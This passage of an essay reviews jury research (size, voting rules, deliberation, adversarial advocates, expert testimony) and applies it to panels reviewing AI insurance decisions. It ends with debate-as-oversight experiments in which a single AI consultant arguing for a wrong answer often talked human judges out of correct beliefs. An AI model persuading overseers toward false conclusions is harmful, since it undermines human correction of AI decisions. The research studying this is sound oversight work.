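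This is a strong argument that larger juries are more predictable, but its benchmark is what the whole community would decide. If a misleading argument would fool most of the community, a larger jury will make the same mistake more consistently. The Constitutional Accountability Center goes further and says that twelve jurors produce better verdicts and convict fewer innocent people. It cites a 1975 mathematical model for the claim about innocent people. Its other main source is a 1975 article by Lempert, who says only that where verdicts differ, those of larger juries are likely to be "of somewhat higher quality".

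Parisi and Singh reach nearly the opposite conclusion with their own model. One of them advised Florida's attorney general in an earlier case about jury size, and Parisi has also filed a brief in Kian's case. In the model, each juror reads the same evidence with some random error and votes to convict if it seems strong enough. If h is the chance that a juror votes to acquit, a unanimous jury of N people convicts with probability (1 − h)ᴺ and acquits with probability hᴺ. Otherwise it hangs (fails to agree). If the evidence would convince 80% of jurors (h = 0.2), six people would all vote to convict 26% of the time, but twelve would do so only 7% of the time. If prosecutors don't retry the defendant, a hung jury has the same effect as an acquittal, so larger juries let more guilty people go.

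The arithmetic is correct, but the model leaves out discussion. It implies that nearly every twelve-person jury would hang on such evidence, whereas Kalven and Zeisel found that only about 5.5% of juries did, so jurors evidently change their votes. *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox*, by Luppi and Parisi (2013), reports that mistrials didn't fall as theory predicted when states adopted smaller juries, but Saks and Marti found that larger juries hung more often. Whichever finding is right, a formula that treats jurors as voting alone can't predict how often they will agree.

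### How many votes should overturn a decision

For the insurer, the number of votes required may matter more than the number of members. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, found in a model that either a large jury without a unanimity rule or a small unanimous one can maximise accuracy without too many hung juries. If an appeal panel can't agree, the original decision will presumably stand, so a unanimity rule would lower both the correction rate and the false-overturn rate, as the strict standard described earlier does.

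The margin of a vote also carries information. Suppose each member is right with probability p, whether the AI decision is right or wrong, and the votes are independent. If the members who want to overturn the decision outnumber the others by m, the odds that it is wrong are

[e / (1 − e)] × [p / (1 − p)]ᵐ

The first factor is the odds before anyone votes. Each extra vote in the margin then multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), which is about 2.3 when p = 0.70. For a panel of five whose members are each right 70% of the time, the chance that the AI decision is wrong is as follows:

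| Disputed decisions that are wrong (e) | After a 3–2 vote to overturn | After a 4–1 vote to overturn | After a 5–0 vote to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 59% | 88% |
| 30% | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 70% | 93% | 99% |

If only one disputed decision in ten is wrong, a 3–2 vote to overturn is more likely to be a mistake than a correction, so the insurer should require at least four votes. A bare majority is enough if half are wrong. These figures apply to votes cast before members talk to each other. They overstate the panel's reliability if members share errors, because five people misled by the same argument provide no more evidence than one.

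### The pull of the first majority

When juries deliberate, the side that starts out larger usually wins. Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct their first votes, and in over 90% of the trials the jury reached the verdict that most jurors had preferred at the start. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated and called this one of the most widely replicated findings in the field. Discussion can still matter, because the majority may win by having the better case, and juries reverse their initial majority in roughly one trial out of ten.

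Social pressure is part of the explanation. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing other group members give an obviously wrong answer. A unanimous majority of three influenced people far more than a majority of eight with one dissenter. The most important factor is whether the person who disagrees has an ally. In *Williams*, the Supreme Court cited these experiments as if only the ratio of the two sides mattered, which would put one dissenter among six in the same position as two among twelve. Smith and Saks point out that the research found the opposite.

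A disadvantage of a panel of five is that it is less likely than a panel of twelve to include people who notice a flaw in the evidence. Suppose one person in five would notice that the insurer's main study excluded patients like the one in the dispute. A panel of five has a 67% chance of including at least one such person and a 26% chance of including at least two. For a panel of twelve, the chances are 93% and 73%. However, members of small juries share talking time more evenly, so a shy member who has noticed the flaw may be more likely to mention it.

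How a jury organises its discussion may also decide whether a minority has a chance of prevailing. Some juries vote early and then argue for their chosen verdicts, while others go through the evidence before anyone takes a side. Devine and colleagues suggest that going through the evidence first helps members of a minority find one another before the majority puts pressure on them. The courts also prefer this approach because it is closer to how they expect jurors to reason.

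### Do groups favour acquittal?

In mock juries, a group that favours acquittal tends to prevail more often than a group of the same size that favours conviction, and evenly divided juries acquit more often than they convict. Researchers call this the leniency asymmetry. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues summarise, two-thirds majorities for acquittal got their verdict much more often than two-thirds majorities for conviction.

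The standard of proof is a plausible explanation for this asymmetry. A juror arguing for acquittal needs to raise only one reasonable doubt, while a juror arguing for conviction has to answer all of them. In 1988, MacCoun and Kerr found the asymmetry in mock juries that had to apply the reasonable-doubt standard, but not in juries that only had to decide which side was more likely to be right. If this explanation is correct, telling the insurance panel to overturn only for clear error would change its discussion as well as its members' own judgements, because those defending the AI decision would need only to show that the matter was uncertain.

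However, the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. In a field study of criminal trials in Indiana (Devine and others, 2004), groups favouring acquittal did not have the advantage they have in mock juries. Real jurors may be more reluctant to release someone they believe is dangerous, or the cases that reach trial may contain stronger evidence than the balanced ones researchers write. The field data also depend on jurors' memories of their first votes. Neither kind of study exactly matches an appeal panel, so the insurer would have to test whether its own panels lean one way when evenly split.

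### Jurors who privately disagree

Jurors can join a unanimous verdict while still disagreeing with it. In a 2009 study by Waters and Hans, nearly 3,500 jurors from felony trials said confidentially what they would have decided as a "jury of one". More than a third would have decided against their own jury's verdict.

Those jurors weren't necessarily right. Some may have accepted that the evidence fell short of the legal standard, and others may have changed their minds again after the trial. But the figure is high enough to make unanimity a poor measure of confidence. If the insurer records only that all five members upheld a refusal, it can't tell whether all five were sure or two of them gave up arguing. It also loses the vote margin, which is useful evidence of whether the decision was right.

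### Facts that nobody mentions

Groups spend much of their time discussing what everyone already knows, even though their advantage over individuals should come from members knowing different things. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, problems in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong answer, but members could find the right one by pooling what each of them alone knows.

Suppose all five panel members remember two points in favour of the insurer's refusal. One member also noticed that the main study excluded older patients, another that the patient's doctor had already tried the cheaper drug, and a third that the insurer had misread a test result. If each point deserves equal weight, the patient has the better case by three points to two. But no member remembers more than one of the patient's points, so all five vote for the insurer at first. With no disagreement to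 resolve, they might never ask what the others noticed.

Even without social pressure, shared facts come up more often, because more people can mention them. If everyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of raising it, a fact that all five members know has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. Groups also tend to return to shared facts once someone has raised them, since several people can confirm them.

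Stasser and Titus demonstrated the effect in 1985 by asking groups of students to choose one of three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, most groups chose someone else, although they had the same information between them. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information, known as a hidden profile, were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

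The problem should be less severe in a hearing, because the advocates present the same evidence to everyone. But people bring different experience, and they notice and remember different parts of the evidence, especially if it is long and technical. Discussion did help jurors in the Delaware experiment pass on simple facts about DNA, but those were facts that both experts had explained to the whole jury, and a group can much more easily overlook a detail that only one member noticed.

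### When discussion makes a bias stronger

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer compared the research on individuals and groups in 1996 and found that a group can be more or less biased than its members, depending on the task, the size of the bias and how the group reaches its decision.

A majority vote can enlarge or shrink a bias that individual panel members have. Suppose 50% of people would uphold a refusal if they thought a doctor had made it, and 60% would uphold the same refusal if they knew it came from an AI system. On a five-member panel that decides by majority, the chance of upholding it rises from 50% to 68%, so a bias of ten percentage points becomes one of 18. Now suppose the evidence for the refusal is much stronger, and 85% of people would uphold it from a doctor and 95% from an AI. The panel's chance of upholding it then rises only from 97% to nearly 100%, a bias of less than three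 points, because the majority would nearly always have upheld the refusal anyway.

Close cases are therefore the most exposed to irrelevant influences. This fits jury research by Devine and colleagues, who found that influences such as pretrial publicity matter most when the evidence is moderately strong, and have little or no effect when it clearly favours one side. This is a particular risk for a panel that hears mainly close disputes.

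These calculations treat discussion as a way of finding the majority. But a group can also reduce a bias if one member points it out and the others recognise it. This is more likely to happen with an obvious mistake, such as counting the same test result twice, than with a general feeling that computers are usually right.

### Truth wins and majority wins

If two members of a five-person panel start with the right answer and three with the wrong one, the panel gets it wrong under "majority wins". Under "truth wins", one person with the right answer is enough, because that person can show the others why it is right. Psychologists have also identified a rule between these two, "truth-supported wins", under which the right answer prevails only if at least two people start with it.

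A panel's accuracy depends heavily on the rule. If each member has a 40% chance of starting with the right answer, a panel of five is right 32% of the time under majority wins, 66% under truth-supported wins and 92% under truth wins. When members are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the panel less accurate under majority wins but more accurate under truth wins, because a bigger panel is more likely to include someone who knows the answer.

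"Truth wins" holds best when members can demonstrate that an answer is correct. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and a colleague set out the conditions for this in 1986. The group must agree on what counts as a valid argument and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are right must be able and willing to explain the answer and have time to do so, and members who are wrong must know enough to recognise that it is correct. Mathematical puzzles often meet these conditions. In a 1998 experiment with a well-known logic puzzle, Moshman and Geil found that about one in ten students solved it alone, compared with roughly three-quarters of the groups. Matters of taste and judgement, such as how much money to award for pain, don't meet the conditions, so the majority or the middle opinion usually prevails.

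An AI dispute can contain both kinds of question. If the patient is 74 and the insurer's study included no one over 70, one member can settle the matter by pointing to the page, even if the other four disagree at first. It is much harder to show that one of two medical experts has weighed conflicting studies badly. A member who sees this may be unable to explain it, or the others may not know enough to follow the explanation, so the panel settles the question by vote.

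A group can also fail to accept a provable answer. Fewer of the Delaware jurors rejected the prosecutor's fallacy after discussion than before. Bayes' theorem demonstrates the answer only to people who can follow it. A simple count of matching men might work better, because one member can draw it on paper and the others can check it.

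## Whether opposing advocates bring out the truth

The main attraction of an adversarial hearing is that an advocate can explain flaws in the evidence to the whole panel. A member who senses that a study is misleading may be unable to explain why. Others who would never have found the flaw in the insurer's evidence only have to recognise it when the patient's advocate points it out. Economists have worked out conditions under which this should succeed, but research on trials suggests that those conditions often don't hold.

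### How opposed interests can inform a naive panel

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses what happens when interested parties try to influence a decision maker with verifiable facts, which they can hide but can't fake.

Suppose the treatment in the invented case helps 40% of patients like the one in the dispute, and both advocates know this and can prove it. The insurer's advocate wants the panel to believe a lower figure, and the patient's advocate wants it to believe a higher one. If the panel believes 20%, the patient's advocate gains by proving the true figure, and if it believes 60%, the insurer's advocate does. The panel's belief can settle only at 40%, because at any other figure one side gains by proving the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that this argument works if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

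The panel only has to accept a proof when it sees one, so it doesn't have to know any medicine or wonder what either side is hiding. A more sophisticated panel could manage with a single advocate, because if the insurer's advocate offered no figure, the panel would assume that the figure hurt the insurer's case. But the panel would have to know which figure to ask for and what the advocate wants. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties doesn't generally make up for a lack of such knowledge, though it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

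A dispute over whether to pay for a treatment meets that condition. The other conditions are harder to meet. Both advocates must have access to the facts, be able to prove them to these five people, and be about equally good at doing so.

### When one side finds less evidence

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and mistakes hand-picked evidence for a random sample. The jury still decides as a fully informed one would, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

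A simple example, leaving out the initial bias, shows how two selective advocates can together give an accurate picture. Suppose the treatment helps 60% of patients, and each advocate reads a different random set of 100 patient records. The patient's advocate presents only the 60 successes from one set, and the insurer's advocate presents only the 40 failures from the other. A panel that doesn't suspect any selection correctly concludes that the treatment helps 60% of patients. But if the insurer can afford to read 300 records, its advocate presents 120 failures, and the panel concludes that the treatment helps only one patient in three, even though every record it saw was genuine.

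Criminal defendants often have far fewer resources than the prosecution. Anthony Ray Hinton's murder trial in Alabama depended on matching bullets to a revolver from his mother's home. His lawyer wrongly believed the court would pay at most $1,000 for an expert, and hired a one-eyed engineer who admitted having trouble with the microscope. The jury convicted Hinton. Better-qualified experts later couldn't match the bullets to the gun, and he left prison in 2015 after almost 30 years on death row. A draft recommendation published by the Department of Justice (2014) cites the Supreme Court's ruling that Hinton's lawyer was ineffective for not understanding how to retain an expert.

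Defence lawyers in other trials have also left mistakes unanswered, as the defence did in the asbestos trial. Garrett and Neufeld examined the transcripts of 137 trials that had ended in wrongful convictions and found invalid forensic testimony in 60% of them, as LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) report in *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors Evaluate Forensic Expert Testimony*. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about the invalid claims and rarely had an expert of their own. Because Garrett and Neufeld looked only at trials that had gone wrong, the 60% figure doesn't show how common such testimony is in general.

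An advocate may not present useful evidence if doing so is expensive. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that having an opponent can then make this problem worse. In the paper's model, each advocate may hold a separate piece of evidence, which they can reveal or hide but not falsify.

Suppose the patient's advocate has a finding that would raise the panel's belief in the treatment from 40% to 55%. With no opponent, presenting the finding gains 15 points. Now add an advocate for the insurer, who may also present evidence. The patient's advocate thinks 55% is the right figure, and so expects any further evidence to move a panel that hasn't seen the finding towards 55% on average, say from 40% to 45%. Presenting the finding now gains only 10 points. If this requires an expert's report that costs the equivalent of 12 points, the patient's advocate will pay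 for it when alone but not when opposed. The panel can then end up less informed than if it had heard from only one advocate.

The effect reverses if hiding evidence costs more than presenting it, for example because the organiser fines advocates who withhold documents. Hiding bad news is then less worthwhile, because the opponent's evidence may expose the panel's mistake. An insurer that runs appeals could therefore do more harm than it realises by charging patients for expert reports, even if it provides an advocate for each side.

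### Claims that the listener can check

In real disputes, advocates can also mislead. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether competition still helps when both sides are free to lie. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a math problem from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the researchers picked two participants at random, showed them the solution and had each recommend an answer to the others. One adviser earned money for every person who then answered correctly, and the other for everyone who answered incorrectly. Everyone knew about this arrangement, but the listeners didn't know which adviser was which.

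The listeners did better than a control group that received no advice, although in theory they should have ignored both advisers. Sometimes both advisers told the truth, and listeners seem to have trusted an answer when the two agreed on it. Such agreement is little use to a panel, because its advocates never agree on the outcome.

In a more relevant version of the experiment, the advisers could give reasons for their answers and respond to each other, with up to three turns each. They were no more truthful than before and always recommended different answers, but the listeners did better than they had with recommendations alone, so the reasons themselves must have helped.

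Penalties for lying and a chance that the researchers would correct false statements also improved decisions. A $1 penalty could work as well as a $15 one, even though a successful liar typically stood to gain as much as $5.50. This is encouraging for anyone designing a hearing, but enforcing a penalty requires someone who can tell when an advocate has lied.

In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), Boudreau and McCubbins compared participants with high and low SAT mathematics scores. The low scorers did worse than the high scorers when advisers gave only recommendations, but the gap closed when advisers exchanged reasons. Even after reading those reasons, participants did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones.

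These experiments are the closest jury research comes to a direct test of the theory, because every question had a known answer. They also made the truth easier to find in two ways. A student can often check a step in a school mathematics problem within a minute, whereas the insurance panel can't check whether an expert has weighed two medical trials properly. The liars were also other participants with no practice at persuading anyone.

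### Cancelling an expert and correcting one

When rival experts give evidence that jurors can't check, the outcome is less predictable. Hans describes the lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup, in which scientists for each side have disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Some juries have found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer, Monsanto. The judge in one trial thought both sides had credible evidence.

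An opposing expert can affect a panel's judgment in two ways. Suppose a panel that hears no opposing expert accepts sound research 70% of the time and flawed research 60% of the time. An opponent who *corrects* the flawed research might lower its acceptance to 30% and leave the sound research at 70%. An opponent who *cancels* the other expert might lower both by 30 points, to 40% and 30%, which makes the panel more doubtful but no better at telling sound research from flawed.

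In the experiment by Levett and Kovera mentioned earlier, opposing experts did more to weaken the defence expert's influence than to help jurors tell sound research from flawed research. The defence expert's research was either sound or flawed, and some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticised the research methods or gave a more standard rebuttal. These jurors returned more guilty verdicts whatever the quality of the defence's research, and whether or not the prosecution expert discussed the methods. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three further studies with other materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the experts. Levett also tried some improvements, such as changing how the experts presented their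 credentials, but concluded that they needed more testing.

Other researchers have found that opponents can have very large effects. Mitchell and Garrett assigned 1,716 people to different versions of a robbery trial. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from a forensic science research centre at Iowa State University, gives the results:

| Fingerprint testimony | Share voting to convict |
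|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Defence expert says fingerprint analysis is subjective | 58% |
| Defence expert finds the comparison inconclusive | 38% |
| Defence expert says the prints aren't the defendant's | 32% |

The prosecution's fingerprint expert added 52 percentage points to the conviction rate. A defence expert's general criticism of the method removed about a third of this increase, and a second opinion on the actual prints removed most of it. Jurors who heard the second opinion were still slightly more likely to convict than those who heard no fingerprint evidence, although believing it should have made them less likely to. The two experts' testimony seems to have cancelled out, leaving jurors to decide on the rest of the evidence.

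A draw is the right result if the prosecution's testimony was worthless, but if it was sound, the jurors lost good evidence. The experiment can't show which was the case, because it measured persuasion and didn't vary whether the prosecution's expert was right. *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich) has the same limitation. Most participants were willing to convict on the unrebutted word of an examiner who linked ammunition to a gun, and significantly fewer were when the defence called an expert. Hearing the defence expert also lowered their opinion of firearms examination in general, but the study can't show whether that was justified.

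In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, the testimony about hair comparison was invalid. A defence expert led to more not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But this trial had no version with valid testimony, so the expert might have been just as damaging to good evidence. Only experiments that vary the quality of the science, as Levett and Kovera's did, can show whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise bad evidence or leads them to discount good and bad evidence alike. Their results are less encouraging.

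If opposing experts cancelled each other out before the insurance panel, the side with the weaker science would benefit. When a sound medical trial shows that the treatment doesn't work, the patient's advocate may need only a confident expert who disagrees. The insurer could use the same tactic against a sound trial that supports the patient. The panel members would then rely on their first impressions, including any tendency to trust the AI system.

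### Cross-examination

Advocates can also cross-examine the other side's expert, which is cheaper than hiring their own, and the expert has to answer. But in an experiment by Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) on a hostile work environment case, cross-examination didn't make jurors more sensitive to flaws in the expert's research, according to Kovera in *Expert Evidence*.

*Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) found that cross-examination of a firearms examiner had no effect on verdicts or on perceptions of the evidence. According to CSAFE, 1,260 people read about a criminal case, and some of them also read the cross-examination. A live cross-examination might have more effect, because jurors could see the expert hesitate or become defensive. That wouldn't necessarily make it more informative, since honest experts hesitate too.

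Mitchell argues in a CSAFE article that a rebuttal expert can give jurors information that is hard to obtain through cross-examination. A lawyer can ask whether fingerprint examiners make mistakes, but if the witness says "rarely", the lawyer can't testify to the error rate. Kovera also raises the possibility, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, that lawyers may not know what to ask.

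A lawyer's objection also gives a panel little help in judging whether the science is sound. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises research in which 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude an opposing expert's testimony, regardless of whether the research was valid. Most described this as part of their usual strategy.

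In theory, cross-examination can make decisions worse. In *Cross-Examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2021) model two parties who gather information and choose what to reveal. When each may try to show that the other is hiding something, true statements too often look false, and both parties put less effort into gathering information. More information can reach the decision maker if a party's own advocate may question that party again afterwards. So if the insurance panel lets the insurer's advocate question the patient's doctor, it should also let the patient's advocate ask the doctor to clarify.

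### The advocate with the better story

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build a story as they listen. In their *story model*, jurors fill gaps in the evidence with what they know about how people behave, then choose the verdict that best fits the story. They prefer a story that is coherent and explains most of the evidence, and they are more confident in it if no other story does as well.

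Pennington and Hastie tested this in 1988 with a murder trial. Johnson had quarrelled with Caldwell in a bar and later stabbed him to death. The prosecution's story was that Johnson fetched a knife and came back for revenge, and the defence's was that Caldwell attacked first and Johnson acted in self-defence. They played a recorded summary of the evidence to 130 students, with each side's evidence arranged either in the order in which the events had happened or witness by witness, as in a normal trial. The content was the same in every version.

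| | Defence evidence in story order | Defence evidence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution evidence in story order** | 59% convicted | 78% convicted |
| **Prosecution evidence in witness order** | 31% convicted | 63% convicted |

When both sides presented their evidence in the same order, the choice of order hardly affected the conviction rate. But the rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution used story order than when only the defence did. The order had no bearing on whether Johnson had acted in self-defence, so at least some of those students must have decided for a bad reason.

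The students heard a short summary and didn't deliberate, whereas jurors in a long trial have more time to build a story themselves. The case was also fairly evenly balanced, which is when irrelevant influences tend to matter most. Still, the experiment helps explain why advocates can struggle to correct a mistake. Jurors can easily disregard a fact about a study's control group, even a decisive one, if it plays no part in the story they are building.

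Advocates can also choose details that make someone look good or bad. Hans describes an experiment by Mark Alicke in which a driver caused an accident while speeding home. Participants blamed the driver more when the reason for speeding was to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present for the driver's parents, although the accident was identical. The patient's advocate could dwell on the insurer's profits, which have no bearing on whether the treatment works.

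### What a better lawyer is worth

The effect of a lawyer's skill is hard to measure because good lawyers may attract stronger cases. Some American courts avoid this problem by assigning lawyers more or less at random. In Philadelphia, one in five poor defendants charged with murder got a lawyer from the public defender's office, and the rest got a court-appointed private lawyer. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that the public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%.

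Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied felony cases that a public defender's office in Las Vegas assigned at random among its lawyers. Clients of lawyers with ten years' experience received prison terms 17% shorter on average than clients of first-year lawyers. The lawyer's law school made no significant difference.

These differences are large, but they reflect much more than persuasion in court. Philadelphia's public defenders worked in teams with investigators, while the private lawyers received low flat fees that gave them little reason to prepare. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so a lawyer may get a better result by negotiating well with the prosecutor, without addressing a jury. The studies also do not show whether the better lawyers made the outcomes more accurate, since nobody knows which defendants were guilty.

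Hans notes that studies of real verdicts routinely find that the strength of the evidence is the most important influence. Lawyers may matter more than this finding suggests, because the researchers measured the evidence as the judge or jurors saw it at the trial, after the lawyers had found the witnesses and chosen what to present. If a skilled lawyer won by making the evidence stronger, the lawyer's influence would count as an effect of the evidence.

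### Predictions for equal and unequal advocates

If two advocates are equally skilled and have the same access to the facts, tricks of presentation should largely cancel out, as the order of the evidence did in Pennington and Hastie's experiment. The result should then depend on whether the panel can check the disputed point. If the insurer's study left out people of the patient's age, the patient's advocate can point to the page that shows this. If the dispute is about which of two statistical methods suits the data, the advocates' arguments are more likely to cancel out. Two copies of the same AI system would probably be about equally skilled as advocates, but that wouldn't make the statistics easier to check.

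The effect of unequal advocates depends on whether the same side always has the better one. Suppose that with equal advocates the insurance panel overturns 75% of wrong refusals and 25% of right ones, and that a better advocate multiplies a side's odds of winning by three. That is a plausible size for the effect, because presenting one side's evidence in story order changed the odds of conviction by a factor of between two and four. The results would be as follows:

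| Better advocate | Wrong refusals overturned (r) | Right refusals overturned (f) | Error after review if e = 30% | Error after review if e = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The insurer | 50% | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| The patient | 90% | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Either side, at random | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If chance decides which side gets the better advocate, the panel upholds more wrong decisions and overturns more correct ones. Its error rate rises from 25% to 30%, regardless of e, the share of disputed decisions that the AI got wrong. If e is also 30%, the panel is wrong as often as the AI was, so the review does not improve accuracy.

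A lasting advantage for the insurer works like a stricter standard for overturning decisions. It is also the most likely kind of inequality, since the insurer takes part in every hearing and can keep a specialist, while most patients appear only once. With e = 30%, this advantage lowers the overall error rate from 25% with equal advocates to 22%, but it raises the share of wrongly refused patients who lose their appeals from a quarter to half. An insurer that looked only at the overall error rate would see no reason to give patients better advocates.

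## Experiments in which people judged AI advocates

Experiments on AI debate largely avoid the problem of one side having the better lawyer, because two copies of the same AI system have the same skill and knowledge. They also use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how often judges are right, which is rarely possible in jury research. Most compare debate with consultancy, in which a lone advocate argues for the wrong answer half the time.

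### Early results

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one human-written argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text, and the arguments didn't help them choose. The same group found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, and reported that judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate (78%) did no better than consultancy (80%). Khan, Hughes and colleagues then got a clearly positive result with AI debaters in *Debating with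 More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

In the last two studies, the debaters could read a short story that the judge couldn't see. They could quote from it, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge knew which to trust. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, and not from exposing bad arguments. The judges in the 2022 experiments could briefly skim the text, which may be why the arguments added so little. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They also trained their judges for weeks and kept only 21 of the 30 they had recruited, so the 88% applies more to a standing panel than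 to five strangers.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges had to decide whether factual claims about the disease were true. They gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either one or two advocates, and then answered again. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, with these results:

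| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both procedures, so the whole difference between the procedures came from right answers that a lone advocate talked them out of. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

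The sceptical judges also did better after debate than after consultancy, but the gap of about five points could be due to chance. They changed their minds in much the same way under both procedures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that debate protects every judge's correct beliefs equally well.

If the consultant's answer counts as the AI decision, the consultancy sessions also give rough estimates of the correction rate, r, and the false-overturn rate, f. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges rejected 37% of the consultant's wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, people rejected 38% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, although the questions and the model were quite different. In both experiments, people who dealt with a single AI system failed to reject most of its wrong answers.

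After debate, judges picked the right side 70% of the time. If one side were defending an AI decision, and judges treated both sides alike, they would overturn 70% of wrong decisions (r = 0.70) and 30% of right ones (f = 0.30). Compared with consultancy, adding an opponent would nearly double both the corrections and the right decisions overturned by mistake. If half of the disputed decisions were wrong, debate would cut the error rate from 50% to 30%, and consultancy would cut it to 39%. If one in five were wrong, debate would raise the error rate from 20% to 30%, and consultancy would raise it to 25%. Either procedure would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 30% of disputes.

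### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, including 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. They knew more about the subject than the judges did, but had no hidden text to draw on.

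Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for some research and then gave up. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, they chose between the specific statements again.

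The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief, dropping some responses at random where necessary. This let them see whether debate corrects more mistakes than it causes, but it also means the accuracy figures don't describe a random sample of the public.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Even so, the consultancy group's average confidence rating rose from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate group.

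The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance. But 57.6% of 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing, and the final gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Combining this group with the people who went on to discuss a debate with others gives somewhat stronger evidence, as 61.3% of them answered correctly after reading the debate.

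Debate helped judges more when they started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which still left them wrong more often than right, while the accuracy of judges who started with the right belief rose from 62% to 70%. A panel's accuracy will therefore depend on what its members believe before the debate. If four out of five people had the right general belief, a single judge would be right about 65% of the time, based on these figures.

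Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. However, the result wasn't significantly better than chance, so it is at most weak evidence.

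### Voting and confidence

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already read debates into 72 groups of three whose members had all read the same debate. They counted the members' answers as votes, but no panel actually voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to the votes of more confident people, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any procedure they tried with human judges.

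Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote among three such people would be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting therefore added around four percentage points. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups, far too few to show that it beats a simple majority.

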